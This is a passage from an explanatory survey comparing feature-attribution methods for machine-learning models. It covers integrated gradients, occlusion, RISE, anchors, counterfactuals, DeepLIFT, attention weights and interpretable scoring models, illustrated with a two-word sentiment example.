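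These are also the Shapley values. The two methods differ for a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, which is the smaller one along the path, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

Software approximates the average along the line with a sum over a limited number of points. In the two-word example, the formula in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" with 10 points gives 0.015 and −0.485, which add up to −0.47 instead of −0.40. With 100 points the total is −0.407. The paper recommends checking this total and reports that 20 to 300 points usually brought it within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Each point requires a gradient, so the method needs access to the network's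 internals.

The plain gradient describes the model at one input, so it needs no baseline. Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the scores of two inputs, so someone has to choose the second one, the baseline. If the baseline for "not good" is the review "good" instead of the empty review, "good" doesn't change along the line between the two inputs and gets zero, while "not" gets −0.80. These values correctly explain why "not good" scores lower than "good", but they would mislead a reader who wanted a comparison with the empty review.

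Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline to represent the absence of features. They suggest a black image, or a vector of zeros for each word, and concede that the zeros are not a valid input for a text network. With integrated gradients, the problem of removing a feature therefore becomes the problem of choosing one baseline. A black beetle can still lose credit when the baseline is black, because its pixels match the baseline. The inputs on the line between the baseline and the original may also be unfamiliar to the network. A faded photograph probably looks more natural than one with random patches missing, but the vector for "not" scaled by half does not represent a word.

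The method has exposed real faults. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, it gave several atoms identical credit although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the network's design made it treat those atoms alike, a fault they could check without relying on the credits.

### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion measures leave-one-out effects and needs only the model's outputs. For the words in "not good", it gives −0.8 and −0.3. Zeiler and Fergus applied it to photographs by sliding a grey square across them, and the resulting map depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

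Feature ablation, the version for tables, is usually stable but can fail badly. For one group of models in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, slightly altering the input changed its explanations by up to 72.6 on their sensitivity scale, compared with up to 0.99 for LIME.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once but don't fit a regression. They darken random parts of the image and give each pixel the average score of the images in which it stays visible:

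importance of a pixel = E[f(masked image), given that the pixel is visible]

For "not good", with each word kept half the time, RISE gives "good" a score of (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.50 and "not" a score of (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. An average of probabilities can't be negative, so these scores mean little without comparison to the average over all four masks, 0.475. "Good" is 0.025 above that average and "not" is 0.225 below it, exactly half the coefficients from the equally weighted linear fit. Whenever masks keep each feature independently with the same probability, RISE ranks the features in the same order as that fit would with unlimited samples, so dropping the regression doesn't help with interactions.

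RISE can also add noise because it divides by the number of times a pixel should be visible on average, not the number of times it was visible. If f returns 0.5 for every image and a pixel is visible in 55 of 100 masks instead of the expected 50, its importance comes out as 0.55, whereas a regression would give it zero.

RISE avoids LIME's dependence on superpixel boundaries. It draws a coarse grid of light and dark cells, enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it by a random distance, so no boundary is fixed in place. The cell size still has to suit the object.

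Both methods share the removal problem. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon. They proposed the deletion and insertion tests in the same paper, and started the insertion test from a blurred image to reduce this effect. They report that RISE matches or beats other methods, including some that use the network's internals. But their deletion test paints pixels a constant colour, much as RISE does, and this similarity may explain part of RISE's success.

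### Anchors

An anchor is a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes such rules as local, "sufficient" conditions. *MAnchors* (2025) formally defines the two measures used to search for an anchor. Precision is the share of altered copies that keep the original class, among those that satisfy the rule, and coverage is the size of the region where the rule applies. The search looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is very likely above a threshold, such as 95%.

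Suppose the classifier labels a review negative when its score is below 0.5, and each of the four masks produces the same number of altered copies of "not good".

| Rule | Scores of the copies that satisfy it | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Keep "good" | 0.1, 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Keep "not" | 0.1, 0.4 | 100% | 50% |
| Keep both | 0.1 | 100% | 25% |

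The anchor is the rule "keep 'not'". Unlike a coefficient, it specifies which inputs it applies to. In the 2018 user study, people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people shown linear explanations or no explanation.

The search needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), used Hoeffding's inequality to decide when one candidate condition was clearly better than all the others. The inequality guarantees that about 740 runs of the model are enough to estimate one rule's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, but a long text has many candidate rules. The later version treats the search as a bandit problem, in which the program chooses at each step which candidate to sample next.

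Anchors can become complicated or cover very few cases near the decision boundary, as *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) points out. People often most want explanations for predictions near that boundary.

Anchors also have the removal problem, because precision depends on how the copies are made. Sarpong and Commey describe the distribution of these copies as closely related to LIME's. *GANchors* (2019) argues against the original method for images because it produces pictures unlike the training data. In the review, if half the copies replaced "good" with "bad" and the classifier called "not bad" positive, the precision of "keep 'not'" would fall from 100% to 50%, and the rule would no longer be an anchor.

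### The smallest change that reverses the answer

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that reverses the prediction. For the review "not good", that change is deleting "not", which raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and makes the prediction positive. Deleting "good" raises the score only to 0.4. Finding a counterfactual requires only the model's outputs, although gradients can speed up the search.

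An anchor and a counterfactual together can reveal an interaction that a linear fit misses. In the two museum prompts, the passages had the same coefficients whether they repeated one fact or each held half of it. When they repeat the fact, either passage alone is an anchor for the answer "5 pm", and a counterfactual must delete both. When each holds half, the anchor must include both passages, and deleting either one changes the answer.

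A counterfactual compares the input with one specific alternative, so it doesn't need a neutral replacement for a removed feature. The difficulty is instead in choosing which changes to allow and how to measure their size. Rudin gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified for a loan with $1,000 less debt, and objects that the smallest change may differ from one person to another. One applicant could repay $1,000 tomorrow, while another would find it easier to work more hours, and the lender's data usually doesn't show which change is easier for a given applicant.

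### Passing the score back through the layers

Relevance propagation passes the score back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input features. A fixed rule determines how each unit divides its share among the units that fed it. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are two well-known versions. Both need access to the network's internals, but they don't require thousands of runs on altered inputs.

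Sundararajan and colleagues write that the two methods avoid flat regions by using a baseline and replacing rates of change with differences over a large step. Multiplying these differences from layer to layer can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Their example uses ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The credits below are for the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

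| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

The networks give the same output for every input and differ only in where they subtract the 1. DeepLIFT gives the first input more credit in the second network because the subtraction happens before the network combines the two inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that always give such networks the same attributions. LIME does too, since it uses only the outputs.

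Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer studying how one network processes its input may want to see the difference, but an applicant who wants to know what the decision depended on should not get a different answer because a programmer moved a subtraction.

### What attention weights leave out

A language model's attention weights are easy to extract and appear to show which words are important. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how these weights relate to gradients and LIME in a text classifier with a single attention layer.

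With one set of attention weights, the classifier's score f is the sum of α × c over all words. Here α is the word's attention weight and c is the value that the word contributes at full attention. The weight itself comes from a number m, which measures how well the word matches what the layer is looking for, and α is proportional to eᵐ. In this notation their results become:

| Explanation | Credit for a word |
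|---|---|
| Attention | α |
| Gradient × input | αc + αm(c − f) |
| LIME, for a long text | roughly proportional to αc − α₀c₀ |

The gradient has a second term because changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. In the LIME row, α₀ and c₀ belong to the placeholder that replaces the word.

Attention weights leave out c. A word with a large weight and a c of zero has no direct influence on the score, yet attention would rank it first. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a prediction. In one negative review, attention weights ranked "popular" first, while the gradient methods and LIME did not. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it lowered the score.

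The formula for LIME also shows that even an important word gets a coefficient close to zero if the placeholder that replaces it happens to contribute as much as the word does. Attention does not require removing words, but it does not measure their effect on the prediction.

Lopardo and colleagues recount an earlier dispute about attention. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't correlate as they should with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights doesn't change predictions as it should. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such experiments alter the weights without retraining the rest of the network. They consider attention one possible explanation, not the only one.

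The mathematics supports the sceptics' view, but only for a single layer. In deeper networks the approximation errors can build up, and each position already mixes information from several words. AT2 learns to predict the effects of removals from attention weights, which suggests that the weights hold useful information, but it needed actual removals to learn how to use them.

### Recent tests on language models

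Recent comparisons mostly use small open models, because gradient, propagation and attention methods need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the newest commercial systems. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested several of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens that each ranked highest. On its combined score (higher is better), integrated gradients reached 61.6 for reading comprehension but only 14.6 for factual knowledge and 11.1 for the sentiment of film reviews, so one benchmark is not enough to choose a method. The paper's own propagation method did best overall.

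*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) kept the underlying methods but changed how it combined their results. Its graph passes credit from the answer through the model's earlier output to the prompt, instead of linking answer and prompt in one step. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this improved five existing methods in all 40 tests, which again altered the input, by 11% on average. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods including LIME, occlusion and gradient methods on six models, but uses only seven prompts, too few to rank the methods.

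Another check is to change something inside the model and compare the effect with the attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this by strengthening or weakening each of 116 internal features. With a linear classifier, the correlation between the size of the attributions and the size of the effects was 0.26 for both SHAP and integrated gradients. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, so using these attributions to decide whether to strengthen or weaken a feature would be guessing. The classifier's own coefficients did much better on direction, at 0.41.

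### Models that people can read

Rudin instead proposes avoiding the need for a separate explanation. One of her examples is a scoring system that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24, one for at least two prior arrests, and a few others based on arrest history. It subtracts one for being 40 or older. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. Without the point for age, the predicted risk would be 50.0%.

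A reader can see both numbers without changing any input. The comparison still has a baseline, since zero points for age means being 25 to 39, but that baseline is explicit in the model and everyone uses the same one.

An algorithm finds such models by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is computationally hard, and Rudin grants that it can take considerable expertise. She thinks the effort is worth it when a mistake could keep someone in prison.

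Rudin's case for high-stakes decisions doesn't rest only on the accuracy of explanations. Judges have to combine a risk score with facts that the model ignores. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A printed scoring system would make the omission obvious. She adds that COMPAS needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

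The argument about judges is strong, because a list of attributions for a model's features can't show which facts are missing from the model. The argument about typing errors supports shorter forms. Rudin says COMPAS would be readable if it weren't a trade secret, but publishing it wouldn't reduce the number of entries on the form.

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model is. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence that the stronger rule depends on. Rudin had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she had worked mainly with tabular data.

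Language models are a harder case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: it must predict the effect of altering the input, and the model must have seen such alterations in training. The paper says that gradients fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. The claim about gradients is too broad, since they exactly predict the effect of deleting either word in the two-word example, but it is fair for networks with flat regions. The paper's remedy is to train the model on partly masked texts, as Hase and colleagues did.

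### Choosing by the question

The methods measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not necessarily an error. The last column gives the results for "not good" where the four scores are enough to determine them.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Removal problem | "Not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the score respond to a tiny change? | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Internals | Avoids it | "not" −0.8, "good" −0.3 |
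| How does each feature contribute to the difference from a baseline? | Integrated gradients | Internals | Moves it to the baseline | "not" −0.45, "good" +0.05 |
| What happens if one part is hidden? | Occlusion | Outputs | Shares it | "not" −0.8, "good" −0.3 |
| How high is the average score when a part is visible? | RISE | Outputs | Shares it | "not" 0.25, "good" 0.50 |
| What is enough to keep the prediction? | Anchors | Outputs | Shares it | Keep "not" |
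| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Counterfactual explanation | Outputs | Moves it to the allowed changes and their size | Delete "not" |
| How does credit pass through this network's layers? | Relevance propagation | Internals | Moves it to the baseline and the propagation rule | Depends on the network |
| Which words did a layer draw on? | Attention weights | Internals | Avoids it, but measures no effect | Depends on the network |
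| How does the model calculate its score? | Model readable by design | The whole model | Avoids it, with reference values in the model itself | The formula for f |
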